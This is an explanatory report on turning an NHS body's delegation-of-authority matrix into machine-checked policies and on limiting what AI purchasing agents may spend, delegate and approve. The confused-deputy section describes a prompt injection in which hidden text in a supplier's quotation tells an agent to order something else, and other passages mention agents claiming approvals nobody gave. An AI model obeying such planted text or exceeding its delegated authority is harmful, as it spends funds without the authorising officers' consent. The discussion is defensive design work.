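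| Row | Wording of the limits | Problem value | Result under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Chief financial officer below £200,000, minister above £200,000 | Exactly £200,000 | Denied, whoever approves |
| Asset sales | One departmental body between £5 million and £30 million, another between £30 million and £50 million, a minister and the Treasury as well above £50 million | Exactly £30 million or £50 million | The board's endorsement is enough |
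| Redundancies | A departmental committee approves ten or more cases. For ten or fewer, each under £100,000, the department's sponsor team approves and the committee only receives information | Exactly ten cases, each under £100,000 | Both must approve |

The first two gaps look similar but have opposite effects. No rule covers a grant of exactly £200,000, so the software refuses it, which is inconvenient, but no money leaves without authority. A £30 million asset sale does match a rule, because the board must endorse every sale above £5 million. No outside approver's band includes £30 million, so the board's endorsement is enough, even though a £29 million sale would also need the department's approval. Refusing requests that match no rule does not prevent this, because the sale matches the board's rule.

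For the ten redundancies, the formula combines the two lists and requires both approvals. That is cautious, but it hides a contradiction, because the same committee must approve the cases under one clause but is only informed of them under the other. The row also has a gap, since neither clause applies if a programme has fewer than ten cases and one of them costs exactly £100,000.

Ordinary tests find these problems only if someone thinks of the exact number. Automated policy analysis works differently. It translates the rules into a logical formula and uses a program called an SMT solver to search for values that make the formula true. To look for a gap in the grants row, the formula is:

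```
x > 0   and   not (x < 200,000)   and   not (x > 200,000)
```

The only solution is x = 200,000. To check whether the redundancy clauses overlap, the solver searches for a number of cases *n* with n ≥ 10 and n ≤ 10, and returns n = 10. If no solution exists, the solver can prove that for every possible amount, which a list of tests cannot do.

The analyst still has to choose the right check. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds that suit this problem. A "floor" is a set of requests that the rules must allow, and a "ceiling" is a limit on what they may allow. For grants, a suitable floor is "any positive amount, with every listed approval on file". The check fails and returns £200,000 as a counterexample. The same floor would miss the problem with asset sales, because the rules allow a £30 million sale. Catching that problem requires the ceiling "no sale above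 £5 million without an approval from the department".

A matrix that states some limits with VAT and others without it can produce false alarms. If the solver treats the two amounts as unrelated, it may report a conflict for an impossible project, such as one costing £9 million without VAT and £60 million with it. The programmer has to add a rule that VAT cannot exceed 20% of the price.

AWS has released analysis tools for Cedar that translate rules into formulas, and says it has proved that the translation matches how Cedar evaluates rules. That proof matters because a faulty analysis gives false confidence. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) notes that subtle translation mistakes are hard to catch by testing, and describes a framework for proving such analyses correct.

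The tools can also compare two versions of a policy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts "unless" the product is a limited edition. A developer adds a second condition to the exception, requiring the order to exceed 200 units. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the change looks stricter. NHSBT could use the same comparison on its 2026 draft to confirm that raising the board's threshold changes the approvals only for contracts between £10 million and £20 million.

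### Who may close a gap

A programmer could change "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in a few seconds, which would give the decision on a sale of exactly £30 million to the department's Investment Committee. Changing the symbol in the band below would give it to the sponsor team instead. Either edit determines who has authority over the sale, and a programmer has no power to determine that.

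The scheme makes the Audit Risk and Governance Committee responsible for approving it, and the 2026 revision went to the board. But NHSBT may not be able to settle these cases alone. The table cites department documents for the limits on asset sales, grants and redundancies, so the department probably owns those limits. The first step would be to compare the table with those documents, in case NHSBT introduced the error while copying. Until the owner of the limits answers, the rules should refuse requests at the disputed values and refer them to a named person.

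### How well language models translate policies

Encoding a long policy by hand is slow, so researchers and vendors have tried using language models to do it. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that generated rules are correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction. Results from 2026 suggest that models now almost never write invalid code but get the policy's meaning wrong much more often.

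In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave two frontier models 375 written requirements and checked the resulting Cedar policies with a solver. GPT-6 Astra produced valid Cedar for 98% of the requirements, but only 34% of its policies passed every check. Claude Opus 5 produced valid Cedar for every requirement, and 31% of its policies passed every check. Each model had one attempt and no feedback.

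One of their requirements, which could easily come from a delegation policy, lets finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also have approval, unless the manager is working from the company's own network. This exception should lift only the invoice condition. An obvious way to write it is as a separate "permit" rule, which is valid but also lets managers on the network issue payments at midnight.

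Another automated system generated the checks behind those scores, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous text. The kind of feedback a model gets also makes a large difference. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model that got 43% of the policies right. Showing it which checks it had failed, with examples, raised the figure to 64%, while telling it only that it had failed added two percentage points.

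Training on a single organization helped even more. After about a thousand examples with the same vocabulary and actions, the small model solved 243 of 256 new cases. The organization was synthetic, though, and few real organizations have a thousand verified policies to train on.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy compared generating Rego from a single prompt with using a staged system that first splits each sentence into parts, such as the person, action and condition. On 372 policy statements, the staged system produced a working policy for 50.3% and the single prompt for 15.3%. Much of that gap comes from statements for which the single prompt returned no code. On the 77 statements that both methods attempted, the staged system scored 91% and the single prompt 74%. A policy counted as working if its code compiled, met style rules and passed generated tests, which is a lower standard than matching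 the policy's meaning.

They list four typical errors, and each has a likely counterpart in a delegation matrix:

- **A dropped condition.** "Where the contract contains IT spending" disappears, and the CDIO is either always or never required.
- **A role in place of a person.** "The executive director of this directorate" becomes any executive director.
- **A missing prohibition.** The code contains no rule for an action that the policy forbids. This does harm if another rule permits the action.
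- **No default answer.** A request that matches nothing gets no result, and the enforcement point may let it through.

The exact percentages mean little because the samples in these categories were small. The single prompt omitted the ownership condition in three of five policies and mishandled five of eight prohibitions.

Human-written rules are also an imperfect standard. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 228 software projects that use policy languages and found that 41% to 56% of the developers' own policies, depending on the language, failed the official validation tools. Its system generated new policies from each project's code, comments and documentation, and a different model wrote test requests from the same material. The generated policies gave the expected answer in 82% to 86.5% of tests for Cedar and 76% to 80% for Rego.

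In an experiment on 12 of the Cedar projects, the rules agreed with 92% of the tests when all the material was available, but only 58% when just the documentation was. This is especially relevant to a matrix because a written policy often leaves out facts that the software needs, as NHSBT's table does when it refers to guidance on the intranet.

All of these studies used sentences or software projects. A delegation matrix has merged cells, column headings that change the meaning of an entry and footnotes that override it. The published accuracy figures may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would handle NHSBT's ten pages.

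### Commercial tools

Commercial platforms already offer this kind of translation. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that teams could write agent policies in plain English and have a language model convert them to Cedar rules. The service then checks that the rules refer to real tools and fields, and uses formal analysis to find rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. Any errors it finds are used to guide corrections.

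AWS reports that this loop makes the generated policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. The checks would catch a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", but not a limit of £3 million where the matrix has £300,000, because either number makes a sensible rule. To detect that error, the software needs a separate statement of what the organization intended.

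According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service deletes generated policies after seven days unless someone creates a permanent policy from them, and users should review them within that time.

### What human review adds

Vatsa and colleagues provide the best evidence on where review should happen. Their system breaks the requirements into small statements and asks a reviewer to approve each one. It then calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved statements, and a model writes the policy only after that. On 200 cases with a known correct answer, this method produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

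Three of the other 22 runs never finished. The remaining 19 produced policies that passed every check but were still wrong, because the checks were wrong. In most cases, the floor included requests that the correct policy denies. A solver only checks whether a policy matches its target, so it doesn't detect a target that misstates what the organization meant.

A reviewer is most useful before anyone writes the rules, while the vocabulary can still be changed. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets band members download an album. If the software records only that a person is a "band member", members of any band can download it. No later check can find the mistake, because the data doesn't record which band a person belongs to. "Executive director" raises the same problem at NHSBT, where the software must also record the directorate.

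There is little evidence that people review the policies well. The system can use a person or a model as the reviewer, but Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the version with human reviewers. They did ask 14 people to compare policy excerpts, who preferred the system's version in 82 of 98 answers. That suggests the output is readable, but it doesn't show that a finance officer would spot a wrong limit.

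Reviewers who know the matrix may not know Cedar or Rego, so they may need to see the rules in another form. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that translates each rule back into an English sentence. A second model call compares that sentence with the original, and the system sends doubtful rules to a person along with the original sentence. Worked cases may be even easier to judge. For example, a finance officer can quickly say whether a £600,000 IT contract needs the four approvals that the software lists.

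A model can draft those cases too, but someone has to check them. When Mostofa and colleagues reviewed a sample of 390 machine-written tests, between 91.5% and 96.9% were correct, depending on the language. They also warn that rules and tests based on the same material can share mistakes. For a ten-page matrix, it may be safer for a person to write the rules and use a model to suggest awkward cases, with the finance team deciding the right answer to each.

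## Deciding how much authority the agent holds

A delegation-of-authority matrix assigns powers to human offices, and rules written from it check requests against those powers. An AI agent holds no office, so someone must decide how much of an officer's authority it may use.

Adding a "purchasing agent" row to a delegation matrix would not make the software an officer. NHS Blood and Transplant defines its officers as the executive members of its board, its executive directors and any other employees with delegated powers. NHS England, a separate national body, may by law delegate its functions to its members, employees and committees, and to certain other public bodies. An AI agent fits neither list. It is safer to say that the agent uses an officer's authority, and that any row of its own only sets a limit on that use.

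### Three ways to set the limit

The agent could have the same limit as its user. This needs no new entries in the matrix, and any change to the user's limit applies to the agent too. But if a director with a £250,000 limit asked the agent to buy a box of printer paper, the agent would have authority to spend £250,000. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues describe an agent that pays bills on time to avoid late fees. It needs permission to move money, and the same permission would let it make a risky investment.

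The agent could instead have its own row in the matrix, with the same limit for every user, say £10,000. Finance staff could set the limit based on the agent's track record, and auditors could find it in the matrix. But if this row is the only check, a temporary worker with no purchasing authority could get £10,000 of equipment by asking the agent.

The remaining option is to let the agent do only what the user's, the agent's and the task's limits all allow. This avoids both problems, because the temporary worker's limit of zero prevents the agent from buying anything for them, and the small task limit for printer paper restricts how much the agent can spend on it. However, somebody has to set and maintain all three limits.

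### Combining the limits

Suppose an NHSBT director who may approve projects of up to £250,000 asks a purchasing agent to buy stools for a laboratory refurbishment. The organization has capped the agent at £10,000, and the director allows £4,000 for the task. The lowest figure applies:

```
limit = min(user, agent, task)
      = min(£250,000, £10,000, £4,000)
      = £4,000
```

The software should also report which limits an order exceeds, because that determines who can deal with it.

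| Order, excluding VAT | Limits exceeded | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| £3,800 | None | The agent may go ahead |
| £4,200 | Task | The director may raise the task limit |
| £12,000 | Task and agent | The director must handle the order personally |
| £260,000 | All three | The request goes to an executive director |

The combined limit doesn't replace the rest of the matrix, so the £3,800 order still needs commercial approval if it goes to an outside supplier. The three figures must also measure the same thing. If the director's £4,000 includes VAT at 20%, the task limit is £3,333 before VAT, and the £3,800 order is too large. The limit applies to a single order, so a running total is needed to catch a series of small orders that together exceed it.

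For suppliers, cost centres and types of purchase, the software takes the overlap of three lists instead of the lowest of three numbers. If the director may buy anything for the directorate, the agent's row covers furniture and stationery, and the task is to buy stools, the agent may buy stools. If the agent's row covers only travel, the three lists have nothing in common and the agent may buy nothing.

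Having three limits also reduces the harm a mistake can do. If a language model records the director's "£4,000" as £40,000, the agent still cannot spend more than £10,000 on an order.

*Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) describes Cedarling, a small decision point built on Cedar that can require separate permission for the person and for the software acting on that person's behalf. Enforcing the task limit as well would need a further rule.

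Task limits are the hardest to write because tasks are often open-ended, whereas a rule can list resources one by one. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish resource scoping, which specifies the data, accounts and tools an agent may use, from task scoping, which specifies the actions or workflows it may carry out. They would enforce formal limits on resources and treat plain-language task descriptions mainly as guidance. For the stools, the amount, cost centre and supplier can be firm limits, while "suitable for a teaching laboratory" is guidance.

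In the paper's design, the user writes the limits in ordinary language, a language model turns them into formal rules, and the user reviews the result. The user then signs a delegation that links their identity to the agent's and can state the limits and an expiry date. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open how reliably a model would translate the limits. The low scores for machine-written policies in the previous section suggest that the user's review would matter a lot.

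### A framework with proofs

*Overlaying Governance* puts combined limits on a formal footing. It takes an organization's existing rules about people, written as relationships such as "Alice may view this folder", and adds delegations to agents on top. The main theorem says what must be true whenever an agent has permission:

```
agent a may do r to object o   ⇒   there is a person u such that
    u may do r to o,
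    valid delegations lead from u to a, and
    a has an active session in a scope that covers o
```

A scope is a part of the organization, such as a department or project. The paper also proves that adding agents leaves people's own permissions unchanged. If nobody satisfies the conditions anymore, for example because the user lost access to the folder, the agent loses access too. These proofs apply to rule sets that meet certain requirements, such as keeping people and agents as separate types.

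The worked examples concern documents and code, not purchases. A designer could attach a condition such as "amount at most £4,000" to each delegation. The chain would then be valid only if the amount met every condition, so the lowest limit would apply. But under the framework, the designer defines what counts as a narrower delegation, so the theorem does not rule out a delegation with a higher stated limit than the previous delegation.

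The experiments compared the speed of ordinary permission checks with that of checks on a system that also contained agents. They used synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every scenario. The mean rose to as much as 2.2 times the baseline because a few checks on the larger data sets were much slower. These speeds are fast enough for purchasing, but the experiments did not include a working agent, a spending limit or an attack.

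### Recording who acted

If an agent logs in with the director's password, the purchasing system will record that the director placed the order. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code. With delegation, the director can withdraw the agent's permission without changing their own password, and the record shows that the agent used that permission.

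Beyer, in an Internet-Draft (a proposal for an internet standard), points out that there is no consistent way to record who authorized an agent, how much authority it received and where its actions came from. A purchasing system could keep its own record:

```
acted_by       purchasing-agent-07
on_behalf_of   J. Patel, Director of Estates
task           laboratory stools, up to £4,000
order          £3,800, excluding VAT
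approved_by    Head of Commercial
```

The director authorized the task in advance but never saw this order, and the record should not suggest otherwise. The record still needs to name the director because, as Bucci and colleagues argue, an agent that may exist for only seconds can never be the responsible party.

### Handing work to another agent

The purchasing agent might ask a second agent to book the delivery. Attenuation means passing on less authority than one holds, never more. If the purchasing agent has £4,000 and passes on £300, the delivery agent may spend £300, even if its own row allows £5,000. The general rule takes the lowest limit along the whole chain:

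```
limit of the last agent = min(L₀, L₁, …, Lₙ)
```

If the purchasing agent passes on £6,000 by mistake, taking the minimum would reduce this to £4,000 without flagging the mistake. A stricter approach is to reject the delegation. Zagidulin and Caballero describe KYA-OS, a specification with a standard field for a maximum amount, in which a single delegation that raises the amount invalidates the whole chain. Rejection seems better for purchasing, because an inflated limit is a sign that something has gone wrong.

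Some designs don't require authority to shrink at each step. In AAuth, a draft protocol for agents, a server that represents the user can judge each step against the overall task, and an agent further down the chain may have access that the previous one lacked. This can be useful when, for example, a payment agent has to read a supplier's bank details, which the purchasing agent doesn't need to see. It is hard to think of a similar reason to let the payment agent spend more than the purchasing agent could. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* allows an agent to combine the authority it receives with its own permissions, but not to pass on authority it lacks.

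Bucci also warns about agents that combine several delegations to exceed what any one of them was meant to allow. If two directors each allow an agent to spend £4,000, the agent is not authorized to spend £8,000 on one purchase, so the software should tie every order to a single task.

Agents should also pass the limit to one another as a number. South and colleagues suggest that one agent could describe its restrictions to another in ordinary language, and the receiving agent would reply with a formal version for the user or the first agent to approve. This is flexible, but if the first agent gives the approval, no person checks whether the formal version keeps the same limit.

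### Whether to forbid re-delegation

Corporate schemes often forbid delegates from passing on their authority. NHSBT's committees, for example, may not delegate executive powers to subcommittees unless the board has expressly authorized it. The case for such a ban is that a board chooses committee members for their judgment, and a subcommittee may not have the same people or experience. The ban also makes clear who is responsible, and the board can discipline anyone who ignores it.

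Zagidulin and Caballero call such bans an anti-pattern in an evaluation that a working group of the Decentralized Identity Foundation agreed in November 2026. A delegate can get around a ban by sharing a password or key, or by carrying out another party's requests in its own name, and the records then don't show the delegation. Bucci and colleagues add that a ban can increase the risk. If Bob may read and update a file but can't give a program read-only permission, the program has to use Bob's credentials and can then update the file too.

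Some of this argument is weaker for a well-built agent. Zagidulin and Caballero themselves recommend keeping cryptographic keys outside the agent, which makes the keys much harder to share. But the agent could still carry out requests for others, and the threat of discipline does not deter software.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the rules separate making decisions from carrying them out. NHSBT's ban concerns executive powers, while Bob only wants help reading a file. An organization could let agents pass on narrow, recorded permissions for jobs such as booking a delivery, but forbid them to pass on approval powers. Cedar can express that ban if the system treats delegation as an action that needs permission. *Overlaying Governance* also allows a limit on the number of further delegations, where zero means none. However, Zagidulin and Caballero note that Cedar can block only the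 delegations that the system submits to it.

### When the office-holder is absent, moves or leaves

An agent can keep working after the person behind it has gone. Bucci uses the term "ghost execution" for one version of this, in which the credentials still work but the purpose they served has ended.

The delegation should be valid only while the person who granted it holds the same office, which avoids some of these cases. A delegation tied only to the person could follow a director into a new job with different powers, while one tied only to the office would leave a successor with an agent working on tasks the successor never authorized. The successor can issue a new delegation. The software must look up the user's limit at the time of each order, not just when the task begins. If the chief executive takes back the director's powers, the user's limit falls to zero, and so does the combined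 limit.

Titles and duties also change, so someone must check existing delegations against each new edition of the scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant's 2026 revision, for example, includes updates where roles and responsibilities have changed.

Absence is harder to handle because the director still holds the office. Under NHSBT's absence rule, an order for £4,200 would normally go to the director's superior. The superior's higher limit should not raise the agent's. The scheme does not specify whether the agent may continue with orders below £4,000 that the director authorized before going on leave. Letting the agent finish routine tasks without starting new ones would be practical, but NHSBT would have to adopt that as a rule.

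The software may also need the reason for an absence. Bradford District Care NHS Foundation Trust (2025) recognizes named deputies in extraordinary circumstances, when the chief executive or chief finance officer is on unplanned absence. A calendar entry marked only "out of office" would not show whether this rule applies.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means one party may not perform two steps meant to check each other, such as requesting and approving a purchase. The combined limit does not enforce this, because it applies to each action separately.

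At NHSBT, two assistant directors must jointly write off certain salary overpayments. If both ask the same agent to review a £2,800 case and approve it for them, each has the necessary authority and the file shows two names, but only one review has taken place. The same problem arises if an agent prepares a manager's purchase request and then approves it on behalf of the director.

Using two agents does not help much if they run on the same model with the same instructions. They have different names in the log but are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 5% of improper requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.25% of them, or one in 400. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss 5%, or one in 20. In general:

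```
probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)
```

Here *p* is the share that each agent misses, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for none to 1 for identical mistakes. If *p* is 5% and ρ is 0.5, both agents miss about 2.6%, more than ten times the figure for independent reviewers.

A separation rule should therefore compare the people, the agents, and the models and instructions behind each step, and refuse the approval if any of them match or if this information is missing. Using a different model for the approval would probably reduce shared errors, but the same invoice can still mislead both models. The simplest safeguard is to bar agents from approving anything that requires a second approver. The person approving should see the original documents, since an agent's summary may repeat the mistake in the request.

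### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Bucci and colleagues describe a compiler that runs with Bob's permissions and takes the names of an input file and an output file. Alice may read Bob's billing log but not change it. She names the log as the output file, and the compiler overwrites it because Bob's permissions allow that.

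The temporary worker who gets equipment from an agent with its own £10,000 row exploits the same weakness. Including the user's limit prevents this only if the software uses the limit of whoever made the request. The published rules in *Overlaying Governance* do not ensure that. Suppose Alice and Bob both delegate to one agent, and only Bob may view a salary folder. If the agent has an active session covering the folder, it may open it for Alice, because a valid delegation chain leads back to Bob. Giving each user a separate agent identity would prevent this.

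The trick can also come from a document, such as a supplier's quotation with hidden text telling the agent to order something else. The agent is still working for the director, so a £3,900 order passes all three spending limits. Bucci describes the authority in such cases as valid but the action as invalid. The limits reduce the possible loss from £250,000 to £4,000 per order, and naming the supplier and the goods in the task would reduce the risk further.

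### Identity-based rules and capabilities

People have long disagreed about how to prevent this problem. Under identity-based rules, the decision point looks up who is asking and what they may do. A capability is an unforgeable grant that names the permitted act, such as "one order of stools from Northfield Furniture, up to £4,000". The software checks the grant that comes with the request and ignores any other powers the holder has. In the compiler example, Alice would have to supply a grant to write to the billing log, and she doesn't have one.

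Zagidulin and Caballero favour capabilities for passing authority between agents. They object that identity-based rules make all of an agent's standing permissions available for every request, including requests that come from someone else. They rate Cedar as not resistant to the confused deputy problem, although its rules can block particular cases. Two capability formats, UCANs and zCaps, are rated as resistant by design.

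Cedar can express the detailed conditions on which a matrix depends better than the capability formats, which allow conditions but have little agreed vocabulary for them. Changes are also simpler under identity-based rules, because a new limit applies as soon as the decision point has the updated policy. A grant already issued to an agent keeps its old limit until it expires or the system that checks it receives notice of its withdrawal.

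The evaluation compares specifications without testing them with agents. Its criteria come largely from a list of seven features of sharing, in which easy onward delegation is a requirement. A finance department that cares more about central control might weigh the results differently. How well a capability protects also depends on its wording. An agent granted "any purchase up to £250,000" would be almost as easy to misuse as one with the director's password.

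Zagidulin and Caballero recommend combining the two approaches, which would suit a matrix. Identity-based rules would check the director's office, the three limits and any approvals, then issue a grant for one order of stools. Before placing the order, the purchasing system would check that grant and confirm that the director still holds the office.

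## Carrying limits in OAuth tokens

A grant for a single order is useful only if it reaches the purchasing system in a form that the system can check. Many organizations would send it using OAuth, a set of standards that lets a program use someone's account at another service without learning their password. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls OAuth the de facto standard for delegated authorization on the internet. The paper, an Internet-Draft that expires in February 2027, lists places where OAuth fits agents badly but proposes no protocol. The poor fit is often because OAuth assumes that a user is present and approves a fixed set of permissions in advance.

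### How OAuth works

Suppose an NHSBT manager asks an agent to buy the software subscription from the earlier example, worth £600,000 over five years. Four terms describe how OAuth would handle the request:

- The client is the program that wants access, in this case the application that runs the agent.
- The protected resource is the system the client wants to use, in this case the purchasing system.
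- The authorization server is the login service that identifies the manager, asks for consent and issues tokens.
- The access token is a digital pass that the client attaches to each request.

The purchasing system accepts a request only if the token is genuine, has not expired and names the purchasing system as its intended recipient. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which consist of structured text and a digital signature. The text might look like this:

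```json
{
  "iss": "nhsbt-login",
  "sub": "manager-118",
  "aud": "purchasing-system",
  "exp": 1796562000,
  "scope": "purchase_orders:write"
}
```

`iss` identifies the authorization server, `sub` the manager and `aud` the intended recipient. `exp` is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. Changing any of these values would invalidate the signature.

OAuth calls the person who gives consent the resource owner. That term fits someone sharing their own calendar, but an NHSBT manager does not own the budget. Clicking "allow" cannot give the agent authority that the manager lacks, so the authorization server has to check the matrix as well as the manager's consent.

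### Why a scope cannot hold a limit

The last line of the token contains an OAuth scope, a short text label for a broad kind of access. A token either has the scope `purchase_orders:write` or lacks it, so an agent with the scope can create an order for £60 or £6 million. A scope is too broad to express permission to transfer €45 to a particular merchant, an example from *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023).

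A programmer could define a scope for each band, such as `supplier_contracts:250k_to_1m`, but the number of scopes then grows as the number of roles did. The nine bands for supplier contracts and projects up to £10 million need 18 scopes if IT and other spending are separate, and 180 with ten directorates. Limiting scopes to named suppliers would require even more. Chen and colleagues call this "scope explosion". Their example is a home with hundreds of smart devices, whose owner would face a consent screen listing thousands of permissions.

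Even 180 scopes would not express the matrix. A token for the £250,000 to £1 million band permits repeated orders of any size within that band. It also can't show that the Assistant Director Commercial has approved the subscription. A scope called `commercial_approved` would apply to every order the agent placed with that token, including orders the officer had never seen.

### Stating the exact purchase

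The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, approved a better format in May 2023. This is RFC 9396, the standard that Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote. It adds authorization details, which are structured data in an OAuth request or token that can state an exact action, amount and recipient. For the subscription, the client could send this:

```json
"authorization_details": [
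  {
    "type": "purchase_order",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "locations": ["purchasing-system"],
    "supplier": "Example Software Ltd",
    "category": "supplier_contract",
    "value_ex_vat": "600000.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "years": 5,
    "contains_it": true
  }
]
```

Every entry needs a `type`. The standard offers a few common fields, including `actions` and `locations`, and NHSBT would define the rest. The authorization server must reject an entry that has an unknown type or field, or that lacks a required field. If NHSBT makes `contains_it` required, a request that omits it fails before the server issues a token.

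The authorization server shows the details to the manager, who may approve only some of them. The server then puts the approved details in the token or returns them when the purchasing system queries it about the token, which is called introspection. The purchasing system checks the order against those details before accepting it.

RFC 9396 standardizes the format for authorization details but leaves the meaning of most fields to whoever defines the type. NHSBT would have to specify that £600,000 refers to whole-life cost and whether it is an exact amount or a maximum. As Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge, there is also no standard way to tell whether one set of details grants more than another. If an agent exchanges its token for one whose details contain no amount, one server might apply the amount already approved, while another might apply no limit.

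Lists can also grant more than their author intended, because an entry grants every combination of the values in its common fields. An entry with the actions "create" and "cancel" and the data types "orders" and "contracts" grants all four combinations. If the agent should only create orders and cancel contracts, the client must send two entries.

For joint approval, NHSBT could add a field listing the officers who have approved the purchase. The client must not be able to fill in that field, or the agent could claim approvals that nobody gave. The standard allows the authorization server to add information while processing a request, so the server could enter the officers' names itself.

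Timing is a more awkward problem because, as Chen and colleagues point out, RFC 9396 assumes the client has the values when it requests the token. If a manager asks an agent to find suitable scheduling software, the agent cannot specify the supplier or price until it has compared several products. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the user approve a budget first. The agent would later submit an exact purchase, and the server would check it against the budget.

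The agent also may not know which fields a `purchase_order` requires. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes a way for clients to look up the required fields and a standard error for requests with insufficient details.

### Recording who acts for whom

The purchasing agent may ask a second agent to draft the contract in another system. Its own token names the purchasing system as the recipient, so the second agent needs a different token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a procedure for trading one token for another. It is an approved IETF standard, RFC 8693. The new token might contain:

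```json
{
  "sub": "manager-118",
  "aud": "contract-system",
  "scope": "contracts:draft",
  "act": {
    "sub": "contract-agent-03",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-07" }
  }
}
```

`act` stands for "actor". The outer entry identifies the contract agent, which is using the token now, and the inner entry identifies the purchasing agent, which gave it the work. Both act for the manager named in `sub`.

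The record appears only if the client submits two tokens, one for the manager and one for the agent. If the client submits only the manager's token, the result is impersonation. The manager's token can also contain a `may_act` entry, which names the party allowed to act for the manager. NHSBT's authorization server should therefore require a token for the agent and check that the manager's token names that agent in `may_act`.

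The standard by Jones and colleagues requires access decisions to consider only the current actor and treats earlier actors as information only. This complicates separation of duties. Suppose the purchasing agent prepares a request and a second agent tries to approve it for the manager. The token names the first agent, but the approval system may not base a refusal on that entry, so it needs its own record of who prepared the request.

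Token exchange also does not guarantee that the new token will be narrower than the old one. The authorization server's policy has to ensure this.

Two drafts would make the record of actors more consistent. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the 2020 standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain over several exchanges, and they propose six formats. Their draft expires on 17 December 2026. McGuinness (2026) proposes a common way to describe actors in different kinds of token in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April draft that expired on 1 November.

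### Asking for a wider scope

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools. *Authorization*, part of the 28 July 2026 version, sets out rules for using OAuth. Under these rules, the program that provides the tool acts as the protected resource. The rules are optional, so a purchasing tool can follow the protocol without checking tokens.

Suppose the agent has a token for reading orders and tries to create one. The tool should respond with a refusal that names the missing scope (shortened here):

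```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="purchase_orders:write",
    error_description="Permission to create orders required"
```

The client then adds the missing scope to those it requested before, asks the authorization server for a new token, and retries the order. The specification's term for this is step-up authorization. Clients should limit the number of attempts so that an agent does not keep requesting a scope it will never get.

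The tool may base the required scope on the details of the request, so in principle it could require `supplier_contracts:250k_to_1m` for the subscription. The manager already using the agent would normally give the consent, so this requirement would not by itself enforce an approval threshold. The specification leaves the workings of the authorization server open, so NHSBT would have to add the step of finding a more senior approver.

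The new scope also outlasts the purchase that required it. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) explains that the July version clarified that clients should keep earlier scopes when they request new ones. This helps with long tasks because an agent that gains permission to create orders can still read them. But if each band has its own scope, an agent that got the wider scope for a £600,000 subscription could also use it for an unrelated £900,000 contract. Step-up therefore works better for adding a new kind of access, such as creating orders, than for approving a particular amount.

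The MCP rules do not build on RFC 9396, so an organization that wants exact amounts in its tokens would need an optional extension or its own arrangement with the tool's provider.

### Putting a Rego policy in the token

Authorization details can describe one purchase well but are clumsy for a range of acceptable purchases. In *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose putting a small program in the token instead. They published a preview in March 2026 and submitted the draft to the IETF in June. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and expires on 11 December 2026 unless they replace it.

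The client writes a policy in Rego and sends it to the authorization server as a new type of authorization details:

```json
{
  "type": "rego_policy",
  "actions": ["create_purchase_order"],
  "locations": ["purchasing-system"],
  "policy": {
    "type": "rego",
    "content": "(the policy below)",
    "entry_point": "allow"
  }
}
```

For a manager who has not yet chosen between two suppliers, the policy might be:

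```rego
package agent

default allow = false

allow if {
    input.action == "create_purchase_order"
    input.supplier in {"Example Software Ltd", "Other Software Ltd"}
    input.value_ex_vat <= 600000
}
```

If the authorization server approves the policy, it puts the policy in the token. The purchasing system then runs the policy on each order. This avoids the timing problem with RFC 9396, because the agent can choose the supplier and price after the token is issued.

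A token has little room for a whole matrix. Liu and colleagues recommend limiting a policy inside a token to 4 KB, since many network devices reject requests whose headers exceed 8 KB in total. The earlier Rego file takes up almost 1 KB and covers only supplier contracts of up to £3 million. For longer policies, the token can contain a reference that the purchasing system uses to fetch the policy.

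#### Can an agent propose too much?

Under this draft, the party that the policy restricts also writes it. The authorization server must check that the policy is valid Rego, contains the named rule, and has no dangerous operations such as calls to outside websites. It must also check that the declared actions and locations stay within the client's registered permissions. Liu and colleagues call this last check an approximate upper bound because it relies on the declared fields and does not require a full analysis of the policy.

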